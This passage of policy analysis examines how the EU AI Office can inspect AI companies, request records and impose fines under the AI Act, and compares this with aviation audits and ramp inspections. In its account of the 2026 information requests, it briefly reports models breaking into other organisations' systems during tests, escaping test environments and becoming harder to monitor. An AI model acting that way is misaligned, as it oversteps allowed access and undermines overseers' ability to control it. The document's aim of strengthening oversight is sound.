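If the Office formally opens an investigation, however, for which it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it must notify the company, and that would give the company time to prepare. Article 75a also allows the Office to use its powers before it opens an investigation, so officials who want to surprise a company should inspect it before opening one.

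A company could still object that it has a right to be heard. Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority adopts a measure, decision or order, and the AI Act extends this right to companies that the Office supervises under Article 75(1). If the right applied to a decision ordering an inspection, the company would have at least two weeks' warning.

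The Office can reasonably answer that a two-week warning would make unannounced inspections impossible, although the law expressly provides for them. Article 18 also allows an authority to act first in urgent cases and hear the company afterwards. But the grounds for urgency must relate to health, safety or other public interests that the law protects, and a fear that files will disappear might not always be enough. The Office would be safer relying on the express power to arrive unannounced than calling every inspection urgent.

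### Judges, police and penalties

Some EU countries require a judge to authorise official entry to business premises. In those countries, the AI Office must ask a national court for permission, and it may also do so as a precaution. The judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To check this, the judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company is involved. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

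Routine visits are difficult in countries that require judicial authorisation. The rules allow the Office to inspect without opening an investigation, but a judge may ask for its grounds for suspicion. The Office will therefore probably need a complaint, an incident or a suspicious document before it can enter against a company's wishes. Aviation authorities need no such grounds to visit an airline.

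If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the officials and, where appropriate, ask for police assistance. The Office can also fine the company up to the general limit in Article 99(4) of the Act, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover can follow until the company admits the inspectors. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €300 million and the daily penalty about €1.4 million. A rich company might pay the daily penalty for a week to keep a damaging file private, but the police could end the delay sooner.

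### An example with offices in Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose an AI company has its headquarters in San Francisco, where it trains and tests its models. About 200 people work in its Dublin office, mostly in sales, law, customer support and product safety. The company provides a model with systemic risk and a public chatbot built on that model. Its duties lead to different powers at the two sites:

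| Duty | Dublin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is an AI (Article 50) | On-site inspection under Article 75a | No entry; written requests and remote inspection |
| Avoid prohibited practices in the chatbot (Article 5) | On-site inspection under Article 75a | No entry; written requests and remote inspection |
| Document the model and have a copyright policy (Article 53) | No entry; request for information under Article 91 | No entry; request for information under Article 91 |
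| Assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks (Article 55) | No entry; request for information or evaluation | No entry; request for information or evaluation |

If the chatbot also counted as a high-risk system, for example because the company offered it for screening job applicants, more duties could justify an inspection in Dublin. Those duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and until then the Office has fairly few reasons to enter.

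Suppose users complain about a companion mode in which the chatbot claims to be human. The Office suspects a breach of Article 50 and informs the Irish authority. If Irish law requires a warrant, the Office applies to an Irish court for one. Officials arrive, show the decision and explain its purpose. They ask the product-safety team whether anyone tested the companion mode and who wrote its instructions. They also copy the test results and related messages.

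The company might object that its Dublin subsidiary only sells subscriptions and that the provider is the parent company in California. This argument has some basis, because Article 75a refers to the premises "of the operator concerned". It would be stronger for a small sales office, but weak if the Dublin staff helped run the chatbot or if the subsidiary was itself a provider or deployer, since Article 75(1) covers companies in the same group that play those roles.

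A more common difficulty would be that the important files are on a server in California, though employees in Dublin may be able to open them. Article 75a allows officials to examine data "irrespective of the medium" on which it is stored, but does not mention where it is stored. The Office could argue that a file that an employee can open in Dublin is available there. The company could reply that limiting inspections to premises in the Union would mean little if officials could use a laptop in Dublin to open all the files at headquarters.

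A case under another EU law favours the Office. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's foreign subsidies rules. Nuctech objected to providing mailboxes stored in China, but the President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand. That ruling was interim, and the foreign subsidies rules are worded differently from Article 75a. No court has yet decided how far Article 75a reaches.

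Officials can't enter the San Francisco office and question its engineers. They can send written questions, order the company to provide access to the chatbot and explain how it works, and order it to keep relevant data. They may also inspect remotely, since only the premises they enter must be in the Union. In practice, a remote inspection depends on the company providing the connection and the accounts.

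### Using chatbot evidence against the model provider

While copying messages about the companion mode, an official finds one from a manager in San Francisco that says, "Cyber tests on the new model aren't finished. Launch anyway, we'll add the results later." The message may show that the company broke its own safety framework and its duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks, but it has nothing to do with whether the chatbot claims to be human. Can the Office use it?

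The Office's strongest argument is the wording of Article 75a(8), which provides that information from these powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". "This Regulation" means the whole AI Act, including Article 55. Lawmakers could have limited the use to AI systems or to the subject of the inspection, but did not. They did restrict the use of information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Recital 32 of the amending regulation allows authorities to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The absence of a similar restriction between the AI Act's own chapters looks deliberate.

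The chatbot and the model also overlap in practice. The amending regulation bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Recital 12 lists cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse requests among the possible precautions. Once the ban applies, an official checking the chatbot's compliance may have a legitimate reason to read about how the company trained the model.

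The company also has good arguments. Article 75a gives the Office inspection powers for its tasks under the section of the Act that deals with AI systems, and officials may question staff only about matters relating to the subject and purpose of the inspection. If the Office could use everything its officials found to enforce Article 55, it would indirectly gain the power of entry that Articles 88 to 94 do not give it. On this view, paragraph 8 adds a limit without removing the others. The company could also cite recital 33's rule against circumventing limits, although that rule concerns the Office's general powers over AI systems and does not mention model supervision.

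EU courts have dealt with a similar problem in competition law. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those stated in its inspection decision, but may start a new inquiry to verify information it came across by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court annulled two later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint before the first inspection, so their discovery of documents about that complaint was not accidental.

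If courts applied this reasoning to the AI Act, the Office should request the test records, launch decision and related messages under Article 91, rather than present the manager's message directly as proof of a breach of Article 55. The company would have to supply this material or risk a fine. The Office could then use the company's answer to supervise the model without relying on the disputed clause.

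This works only if officials found the message by chance. If the Office chose the companion mode as a pretext and gave its team a list of search terms about cyber tests, the company could ask a court to exclude the evidence. The wording of Article 75a(8) may allow broader use than competition law does, but it would be risky for the Office to test this in its first important case.

### Inspections in competition law and under the Digital Services Act

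The Commission has long carried out surprise inspections, mainly in cartel cases. Under Regulation 1/2003, its officials may enter company premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. With a judge's authorisation, they may also enter the homes of directors and employees if they reasonably suspect that records of a serious infringement are there. Article 75a follows much of this model, including the limited role of the national judge, but does not cover homes.

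The maximum fine for obstruction in competition law is 1% of turnover, a third of the maximum in the AI Act. The Commission used this power in 2008, when it fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million because a seal on an office door had been broken overnight.

The Digital Services Act, a closer comparison, requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to children or to elections. Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect their premises and demand explanations of their algorithms, IT systems and business practices. Officials can enter a social media company's office to check how it assesses systemic risks, but they cannot enter an AI company's office to check how it assesses the risk that its model will help someone build a biological weapon.

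Lawmakers may have chosen this difference because the duties for models were new and they expected the Office to cooperate with providers through codes and technical evaluations. Most of the companies also do their research outside the EU, where no EU inspection power would let officials enter without permission. Still, several large developers have research or engineering staff in European cities, and Mistral AI has its headquarters in Paris, so a power limited to the Union would have some use.

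### Whether entry matters for software

An aircraft inspector has to be near the aircraft to see worn tyres, badly secured cargo or an out-of-date chart in the cockpit, and a manager with two days' notice can correct all of them. An AI model has no such physical condition. Its weights may be in several data centres, where a visitor would see racks of identical computers. Officials learn more about the model's behaviour by sending it thousands of inputs from Brussels than by visiting.

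The Office can sometimes catch a company unprepared without visiting it. Article 14(4) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 allows authorities to obtain products under a false identity, so an official could open an ordinary account with the Dublin company's chatbot and check whether it claims to be human. The company could not prepare a special version for inspectors. For the model itself, officials can seek technical access under Article 92, possibly including to the provider's own computing infrastructure. Entry would also take scarce staff away from evaluations, for example if ten officials spent three days in Dublin and a month reading the copied files.

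These arguments are convincing for questions about the product, but much weaker when the question is whether a company follows its safety framework. No amount of querying the model will show that a manager approved its launch before the tests were finished, or that someone removed an engineer from the project after she objected. That evidence is in messages, meeting notes and the memories of staff.

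The Office can request many of these records in writing, but it has to know what to ask for, and the company's lawyers have time to decide which documents fall within the request. During an inspection, officials can use one document to find the next and ask the person who wrote a document what it means before anyone has prepared an answer. They can also seal a room or copy a folder before its contents change. Articles 88 to 94 give the Office no power to seal records and no express power to question individual employees.

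The location of the staff limits this advantage. In the example, the officials in Dublin could question the people who wrote the companion mode's instructions, but the engineers who tested the model are in San Francisco. Even if lawmakers extended Article 75a to models, inspectors could reach those engineers only through written questions, a video call or an invitation. Aviation law solves a similar problem by requiring operators to give access wherever the work takes place. The EU could do the same for AI by letting providers sell their models in Europe only if they admit inspectors to their headquarters, but this would be close to requiring a licence, which the AI Act does not do.

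## Obtaining documents and records

The AI Office cannot enter a model provider's premises to check whether the provider is meeting its duties for the model, so it depends heavily on the documents the provider sends. Aviation inspectors also spend much of their time on documents, but they go to where the files are kept and choose which to open.

### How inspectors check an airline's records

Suppose two inspectors want to know whether the mechanics at the invented airline with 40 aircraft do the repairs they sign for. They start with a complete list of the past six months' repairs, say 1,200, and choose 60 at random. They add some that are more likely to contain faults, such as repairs by contractors at night, but use only the random 60 to estimate how common faults are.

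For each repair, the inspectors compare records that different people or machines made at the time. Pilots report faults in the aircraft's technical log, and mechanics sign there for the repairs. A task card lists the steps of the job, the parts store records what it issued, and the airline keeps records of the mechanic's training and shifts. A complete set of papers proves little if one person filled in all of them, but a mechanic who signs for a skipped job usually can't also change the store's records.

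Suppose a task card shows that a mechanic replaced a hydraulic pump at 2 a.m., but the store's records show that the pump was issued at 9 a.m. The mechanic may have taken a pump from another aircraft, the storekeeper may have made the entry late, or the mechanic may have signed for work that nobody had done yet. The inspectors check the serial number of the pump on the aircraft, look for a record of a borrowed part, and question the mechanic and the storekeeper separately. They then look at other night repairs, because the cause might be one careless mechanic or an understaffed shift.

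Aviation inspectors can check training records against other records. If a pilot's file contains a certificate for a four-hour simulator session, the simulator's fault log and the instructor's roster show whether the machine was working and the instructor was on duty.

EU rules also limit how long crews may work and require airlines to keep duty-time records for 24 months. An inspector can compare the crew roster with the times the aircraft transmitted automatically. Suppose a pilot's flight duty had to end by 22:00 and the roster shows that it ended at 21:55, but the aircraft parked at 22:35. The extra 35 minutes may be lawful, because a captain can extend a duty period in unforeseen circumstances. But the captain must report the extension, and the airline must keep the report. If there is no report, the inspector will want to find out who entered the incorrect time in the roster.

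### How many records to check

If 5% of an airline's records are defective, the chance that 20 randomly chosen records are all sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A sample of 20 therefore has about a 64% chance of including at least one defective record. For a sample of 60, that chance rises to about 95%.

| Share of records that are defective | Chance of at least one in a sample of 20 | Chance of at least one in a sample of 60 |
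|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% |

Twenty clean records are weak evidence that an airline keeps good records. Sixty clean records make a defect rate of 5% unlikely, but if the rate were 1%, a sample of 60 would probably contain no defective records. An inspector would need to check about 300 records to have a 95% chance of finding a defect that affects 1% of them.

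The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise every defect and that there are many more records than the sample contains. If the airline had only 200 records, 10 of them defective, a sample of 60 would have a slightly higher chance, 97%, of including at least one defective record. The sample must also be random. If the airline picked the 60 repairs itself, it could choose them all from the 1,140 sound ones, and the inspectors would find no defects.

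### Records of hazards and risks

Repair and duty records show what staff did. To find out whether the airline manages its risks, inspectors need the records of its safety management system. Section 5.97 of the US federal aviation regulations sets how long an operator must keep them:

- the results of its risk analyses, for as long as the control they led to remains relevant to the operation;
- the results of its monitoring and audits, for at least five years;
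- each employee's safety management training, for as long as that person works there;
- its safety communications to staff, for at least 24 months.

The EU rule, ORO.GEN.220, requires a record-keeping system that makes all the operator's activities reliably traceable, including its safety management.

Suppose a US airline introduced a new approach procedure in 2019 to prevent fast landings at one airport. As long as crews use the procedure, the airline must keep the risk analysis behind it, even if everyone who wrote it has left. An inspector can start with the original hazard report and ask for the risk estimate, the manager's decision, the instruction to crews and the landing data since then. If the analysis is missing, the managers may have guessed, and without landing data nobody knows whether the procedure worked.

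A model provider's risk assessments and launch decisions could leave a similar trail, which the AI Office would have to request.

### What the Commission may request under Article 91

Article 91 does not limit the type of document the Commission can request. Besides the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, the Commission can ask for test logs, minutes or messages if it needs them to assess compliance. It doesn't need to suspect a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks, if the panel gives adequate reasons.

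A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The stated purpose must make clear to the company why the Commission needs the information. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a request to a cement producer because the Commission's reasons were too vague. A demand for every email a provider sent last year would probably also fail, because most of those emails would have nothing to do with compliance.

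The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, this duty falls on the people with legal authority to represent it. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but it remains fully responsible if their answer is incomplete or misleading. The engineer who ran the test does not have to answer or sign anything, whereas the FAA's requirement to produce records also applies to the airline employees who keep them.

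The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. The provider sends its documents digitally, with an electronic signature that meets EU identity standards. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

### What signatories must send and what they must keep

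The AI Office receives some documents without having to request them. Any provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criteria for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that the model will meet them. Signatories of the Code also send their safety frameworks, their Model Reports, updates to both, and reports of serious incidents.

Other documents stay with the company until the Office requests them. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

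Another duty in the same chapter is more useful for checking whether a company follows its framework. Signatories must keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, although they don't have to collect this information in one place until the Office asks for it. Allowing a launch before the cyber tests were complete would surely be a key decision. But the Code does not list the records that must exist for such a decision, so a company could summarise it in two sentences and delete the discussion. Aviation rules, by contrast, require a signed entry for each repair and a start and end time for each duty period, so a missing entry is itself a breach.

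The test samples in a Model Report have a similar limitation. If testers scored 5% of a model's answers wrongly, five randomly chosen samples would include a wrong score only 23% of the time. Five samples help an official understand how a test worked, but they are too few to check the scoring, and the provider draws them itself.

### Fines for withheld or false information

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, for every kind of breach by a model provider. A provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request under Article 91, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refusing access to its model for an evaluation.

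Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those amounts are in Article 99(5), which, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million under Article 101, compared with €100 million at the 1% rate. A lower maximum for refusals might make it cheaper for a provider to withhold evidence of a serious breach than to hand it over.

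Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when the case is before the Court of Justice. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

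Delay costs a model provider less than it costs a company that keeps out inspectors acting under Article 75a. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but gives no rate for them. The Commission can consider the length of a delay when it sets the fine, but a late provider does not face a penalty that accrues daily.

It is also unclear whether Article 101 treats a false Model Report in the same way as a false reply. The article penalises a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission could argue that the quoted words cover anything a provider sends it, while a provider could argue that they cover only replies to requests. If the Office doubts facts in a Model Report, it can avoid this dispute by formally requesting those facts.

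All these fines fall on the company, so an AI engineer who alters a test log risks no penalty under the AI Act. In US aviation, a mechanic who knowingly makes a false maintenance entry can lose their licence, which gives them a strong reason to refuse if a manager asks for one.

### The requests of August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and formal powers as an option when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue was evidently not enough in some cases. An official complained in March that larger providers hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

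The first formal requests most likely went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for all of them, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, wrote on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), but did not name the recipients.

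A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mondaq reported two sets of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. More than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal dialogues received questions about copyright and training data. Mätzler's account of extra questions on Article 55 also suggests that developers of the most capable models received the most demanding questions, but it is unclear whether the figure of 30 includes those developers.

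Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Office's safety questions covered what safeguards companies had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. She called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, Article 55 does not mention outside experts, and the Code lets signatories justify not using them.

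The Commission has not made the deadline public. Virkkunen said that by 9 November, 11 weeks after 24 August, all the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission has published neither the questions nor the replies, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies sent records or only described their procedures.

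In October, reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests, after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission found the companies' voluntary information inadequate and wanted details on security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October reports may describe those letters rather than new ones.

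The Office followed up on 6 November by sending OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

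The November questions are better for finding out whether safeguards work. A company can explain how it uses outside testers by copying from its framework, but it has to check its logs to say how many times its models escaped from a test environment.

### Whether companies had to answer a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it replies with false information. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court. Mondaq explains that the AI Act now also provides for both simple requests and formal decisions for AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1).

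Article 91, which covers models, doesn't make this distinction. Under Article 91(5), the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request. Neither article requires a formal decision first. The implementing regulation refers to a decision when the Commission requests access to a model, but not when it requests information. If the August letters relied on Article 91, as Mondaq's account indicates, the companies had to answer them.

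A company that had ignored its letter would still have had a reasonable defence. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and the company could have said that it understood "simple" in the usual sense of EU law. The only fines that Article 91 requires a request to mention are those for false information, so the letter may not have mentioned fines for failing to reply. These arguments might have reduced or prevented a fine, but replying was still compulsory. All the companies replied, so no court has had to decide the question. The Office could prevent the problem by dropping the word "simple" from requests about models and stating that a reply is compulsory.

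### Choosing records from Brussels

An inspector at an airline can open a cabinet and take out any file. When the AI Office sends a request, the provider's staff search for the material, its lawyers decide what the questions cover, and someone writes an explanation to go with it. Even if everyone involved is honest, the reply may present the provider at its best, because they choose what to include wherever the request leaves room for choice.

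A precise request makes it harder for a provider to answer without giving new information. In the earlier example, a framework promises cyber test results before a new model gets wider access to company computers. If the Office asked the provider to "describe how you ensure that testing precedes wider access", the provider would probably reply by describing its approval procedure, which the Office has already read in the framework.

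The Office could instead copy the inspectors' method. It would first request a list of all tickets (entries in the company's task-tracking software) in which staff asked to widen a model's access in the past year, with each ticket's number, date and model version. If there were 400, officials could choose 60 at random and request the full ticket, original test log and approval message for each. If staff had widened access too early in 20 of the 400 cases, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If officials found one, they could then ask for the minutes of the meeting at which managers discussed that model.

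This method works because the provider does not know in advance which tickets the Office will choose. The provider could leave awkward tickets off the list, but most ticketing software numbers tickets in order, so the Office could see the gaps. To hide a case completely, staff would have to change the ticket, the test log and the messages so that they agreed. The provider could also be fined 3% of its turnover for a false reply.

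EU courts have accepted wide requests of this kind in competition law. In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook to hand over internal documents containing particular search terms, and the EU's General Court upheld the request in 2023. Search terms help when officials don't know which documents exist, because the company's lawyers no longer decide which ones are relevant. Facebook objected that the terms would catch private messages about employees' health and families, so the Commission agreed to examine sensitive documents under special safeguards.

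The wording of a question also affects whether a company must answer it. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand documents and facts, even incriminating ones, but may not force a company to admit a breach. If courts apply this to the AI Act, a provider could refuse to answer "Did you break your framework?" but would still have to state when the tests ended and when staff widened access.

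Even a well-designed request is slower than a visit and gives the provider time to prepare. Article 91 also applies only to the provider, so the Office cannot use it to obtain matching records from an outside tester or from the company that rents computers to the provider. Aviation inspectors can often compare an airline's records with those of an airport or a fuel supplier. The Office can compare records from different systems within the provider, but the provider controls all of them.

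Some records the Office needs may never have been made or may have been deleted, for example because managers agreed by phone to launch early or because the company automatically deletes chat messages after 90 days. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In that case even a truthful reply would be incomplete, and the missing logs would suggest that the company monitors its models poorly.

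The implementing regulation allows the Commission to set the methods and duration when a provider shares information in real time or nearly so, for example through an API, an interface between two computer systems. Such sharing could reduce both the delay and the provider's control over the reply, because the provider could send the Office each test result and each change in a model's access as it happened, before anyone knew which entries would later matter. The regulation does not specify when the Commission may demand such a feed, and a provider could argue that Article 91 covers specific requests rather than permanent monitoring. The Office could first try it with a provider that agrees, for a few months before and after the launch of one model.

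## Checking aircraft on the ramp

In a ramp inspection, inspectors walk around an aircraft between flights. They can do this even if the airline is foreign and they have no right to enter its offices. An airline that gets no warning can't choose what they see, unlike a model provider, which selects much of what the AI Office reads.

### From the flight plan to the report

When an airline from outside Europe flies to Vienna, the Austrian authority can inspect the aircraft under its annual programme of ramp inspections, and must inspect it if it suspects the aircraft of breaking the rules. At least every four months, EASA sends national authorities a list of operators and aircraft that may present a risk. Under *Authority Requirements for Air Operations*, the list includes operators that stand out in the inspection data, foreign operators flying to the EU for the first time, and operators from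 a state that oversees an airline under EU restrictions.

Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of air traffic over Europe, has an alarm function for flight plans filed by listed operators, according to EASA's *Minutes of Meeting Ramp Inspection Forum (RIF) 2025* (2025). Inspectors can therefore find out before an aircraft lands that it is coming, without the crew knowing that inspectors are waiting.

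Two inspectors meet the jet at its stand and show the commander their official identification. They are trained in the areas they check, and each must carry out at least 12 inspections a year to stay qualified. They may also question people on the spot. Transport Malta's *List of Functions / Inspecting Privileges*, for example, allows Maltese inspectors to ask for an oral explanation during a check.

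The checklist has four main areas:

- On the flight deck, inspectors check licences, manuals, charts, fuel calculations and the technical log.
- In the cabin, they check seat belts, emergency exits, fire extinguishers and whether the crew has secured loose equipment.
- Outside, they look for worn tyres, leaks, damage, missing fasteners and doors that don't close flush.
- In the cargo hold, they check the nets and straps, the floor and walls, and any dangerous goods.

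Inspectors check about 44 items on average. If a jet is on the ground for 50 minutes and two inspectors divide the list, each has just over two minutes per item. They must make "all possible efforts" to avoid an unreasonable delay, though they need not let a dangerous aircraft leave on time. To limit delays, they sometimes leave items out. EASA told the 2025 forum that it might train new inspectors to skip items such as how passengers' baggage is stowed when they need the time for more critical checks.

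At the end of the inspection, the inspectors give the commander a form called a Proof of Inspection, even if they have found nothing wrong. If the commander is absent, they give it to another pilot or a representative of the airline. The UK CAA's guidance, *AMC1 ARO.RAMP.125(c) Conduct of ramp inspections*, recommends that the final report list as findings only the remarks on this form. The airline should therefore not learn of an extra finding weeks later, when nobody can check what condition the aircraft was in at the time.

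### Three categories of finding

A finding's category depends on how it affects safety and determines what the authority must do. The examples below come from EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026).

| Category | Influence on safety | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | A fastener is missing from a secondary part of the structure, with little effect on safety | Inspectors tell the commander |
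| 2 | Significant | Someone knew about a defect, but nobody reported or assessed it | The authority also writes to the operator, asks for evidence of a correction and informs the operator's home authority |
| 3 | Major | Several cargo nets or straps are missing, so the cargo could move in flight | The authority also acts immediately, for example by requiring a correction before departure |

For a category 3 finding, the authority can also ground the aircraft or restrict the flight, for example by limiting where passengers may sit. It must ground the aircraft if the crew seems likely to take off without correcting the fault. In the most serious cases, it can ban the operator from flying there. A crew member's confirmed positive alcohol test is also a category 3 finding, and the airline must remove that person from duty before departure.

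EASA publishes standard wording and a category for each common finding, so that inspectors in different countries grade the same fault the same way. According to EASA's *Inspection Instructions and Pre-Described Findings*, inspectors use their own judgement if no standard finding fits.

Airlines at the 2025 forum complained that some inspectors record defects before the crew has finished its pre-flight check. Pointing out a damaged panel early may prevent a delay, but the inspector will never know whether the crew would have noticed it. If the inspector waits instead, they learn more about the crew, but the flight will probably leave late if the crew misses the panel. EASA's view was that inspections are meant to ensure a safe flight, so an early warning may be the better choice.

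### How inspectors reach foreign airlines

The airline in the example holds a certificate from its own country. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other states must recognise its aircraft's airworthiness certificates and its pilots' licences if these meet the minimum international standards. Austrian inspectors cannot visit the airline's headquarters to check whether the home authority issued these documents carefully.

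The Austrian authorities can, however, check the aircraft when it comes to Vienna. Article 16 of the Convention gives each member state the right to search other members' aircraft on landing or departure, and to inspect the certificates and other documents that the Convention prescribes. The authorities don't need to suspect a problem, but they must avoid unreasonable delay. Article 16 does not mention grounding aircraft, and Austria relies on EU law for that. A foreign airline can avoid these checks only by not flying to Europe.

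The European programme, Safety Assessment of Foreign Aircraft (SAFA), began in 1996 as a voluntary arrangement between the heads of national aviation authorities, according to EASA's *SAFA Aggregated Report 2011-2012*. A 2004 directive gave it a basis in EU law. The programme now has two parts, according to EASA's *EU Ramp Inspection Programme*. Inspectors from EU states apply EU rules when they check operators from other EU states. Other inspections, including those of airlines from outside Europe, use international standards, which are often less strict. Countries such as Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also take part.

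Inspectors must enter their results in a central database within 21 days. EASA runs the database, and all the participating authorities can read it, but the public cannot. If inspectors in Lisbon, Oslo and Warsaw each find an unrecorded defect on a different aircraft of the same airline, each might blame one careless mechanic, but an analyst who sees all three reports has reason to suspect that the airline's staff often fail to record defects. EASA can then put the airline on its priority list. The airline's home authority, which is also told of the findings, can enter the airline's maintenance base and investigate.

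### The 2025 figures

In 2025, inspectors from 48 states carried out 10,683 inspections at 346 airports. They checked 6,804 aircraft belonging to 1,229 operators from 143 states. EASA counted 4,754 findings in category 1, 3,048 in category 2 and 2,042 in category 3, or 0.92 findings per inspection. Its detailed list of findings adds up to a slightly higher total, 10,099, which divides as follows:

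| Area | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck | 741 | 1,903 | 623 | 3,267 |
| Cabin | 888 | 520 | 984 | 2,392 |
| Aircraft condition | 2,569 | 709 | 141 | 3,419 |
| Cargo | 572 | 81 | 347 | 1,000 |
| General | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

Most defects on the outside of the aircraft were minor. Nearly half of the category 3 findings came from the cabin, where common problems included unsecured equipment and service carts with faulty brakes. The flight deck had the most category 2 findings, largely because that area includes the technical log.

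These figures do not show how safe the average flight is, because inspectors look for operators that may have problems. Imagine 1,000 aircraft, of which 100 belong to suspected operators. Thirty per cent of those 100 have a serious defect, compared with 5% of the other 900, so 75 aircraft, or 7.5%, are defective. If inspectors check 50 aircraft from each group, they can expect to find defects on about 17.5% of them, more than double the true rate. If they choose their targets better next year, the rate they find will rise even if every airline is as safe as before.

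Comparing groups of airlines is difficult for the same reason. In 2025, inspectors made about 22 category 3 findings per 100 inspections of foreign airlines' aeroplanes and about 17 per 100 inspections of commercial operators from the EU and its close partners. Foreign airlines may have been less safe, but the authorities may also have targeted the weaker ones among them more heavily, and the inspectors applied different standards to the two groups.

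EASA calculates a "SAFA ratio" from each operator's findings. At the forum, EASA described it as "not a safety indicator but a tool for deeper analysis" and warned against comparing operators directly. EASA thought stricter guidance from 2022 might explain part of a recent rise in findings. A few findings can change a small fleet's ratio considerably, and EASA told operators that a task force was reviewing the calculation.

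The Free Press Journal reported in 2026 that Air India's ratio had reached 1.96, then fallen to 1.76 after further inspections and corrective work. The newspaper linked many of the defects to the fleet's age. The ratio alone can't show whether an airline neglects its old aircraft or maintains them properly but has more small faults. To find out, an authority would have to compare similar aircraft and examine how the airline deals with defects, preferably using inspections that weren't prompted by suspicion.

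### What a worn tyre reveals about safety management

An inspector who finds a tyre worn beyond its limit can be sure of the tyre's condition, but not of why it is still on the aircraft. A hard landing an hour earlier may have damaged it, a mechanic may have missed the wear, or managers may have cut the stock of spares so far that staff routinely put off tyre changes. Only the last explanation clearly points to a weakness in the safety management system.

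The inspector can use the technical log to help choose between these explanations. If mechanics recorded the wear two days ago and planned a change for tonight, they noticed the problem but perhaps misjudged the limit. If the tyre isn't in the log, either the damage is new or several people have walked past it without reporting it. In 2025, inspectors recorded 604 findings in which nobody appeared to have identified or monitored a significant defect, and 221 in which staff knew about a defect but had not reported or assessed it. Together, that is about one finding for every 13 inspections, whereas wheels, tyres and brakes accounted for only 62 findings.

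OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, therefore advises crews to make sure the log covers any defect an inspector could see. An airline that follows this advice every day will manage its defects better, but if it does so only before flights to Europe, its inspection results will improve while its safety management may stay as weak as before.

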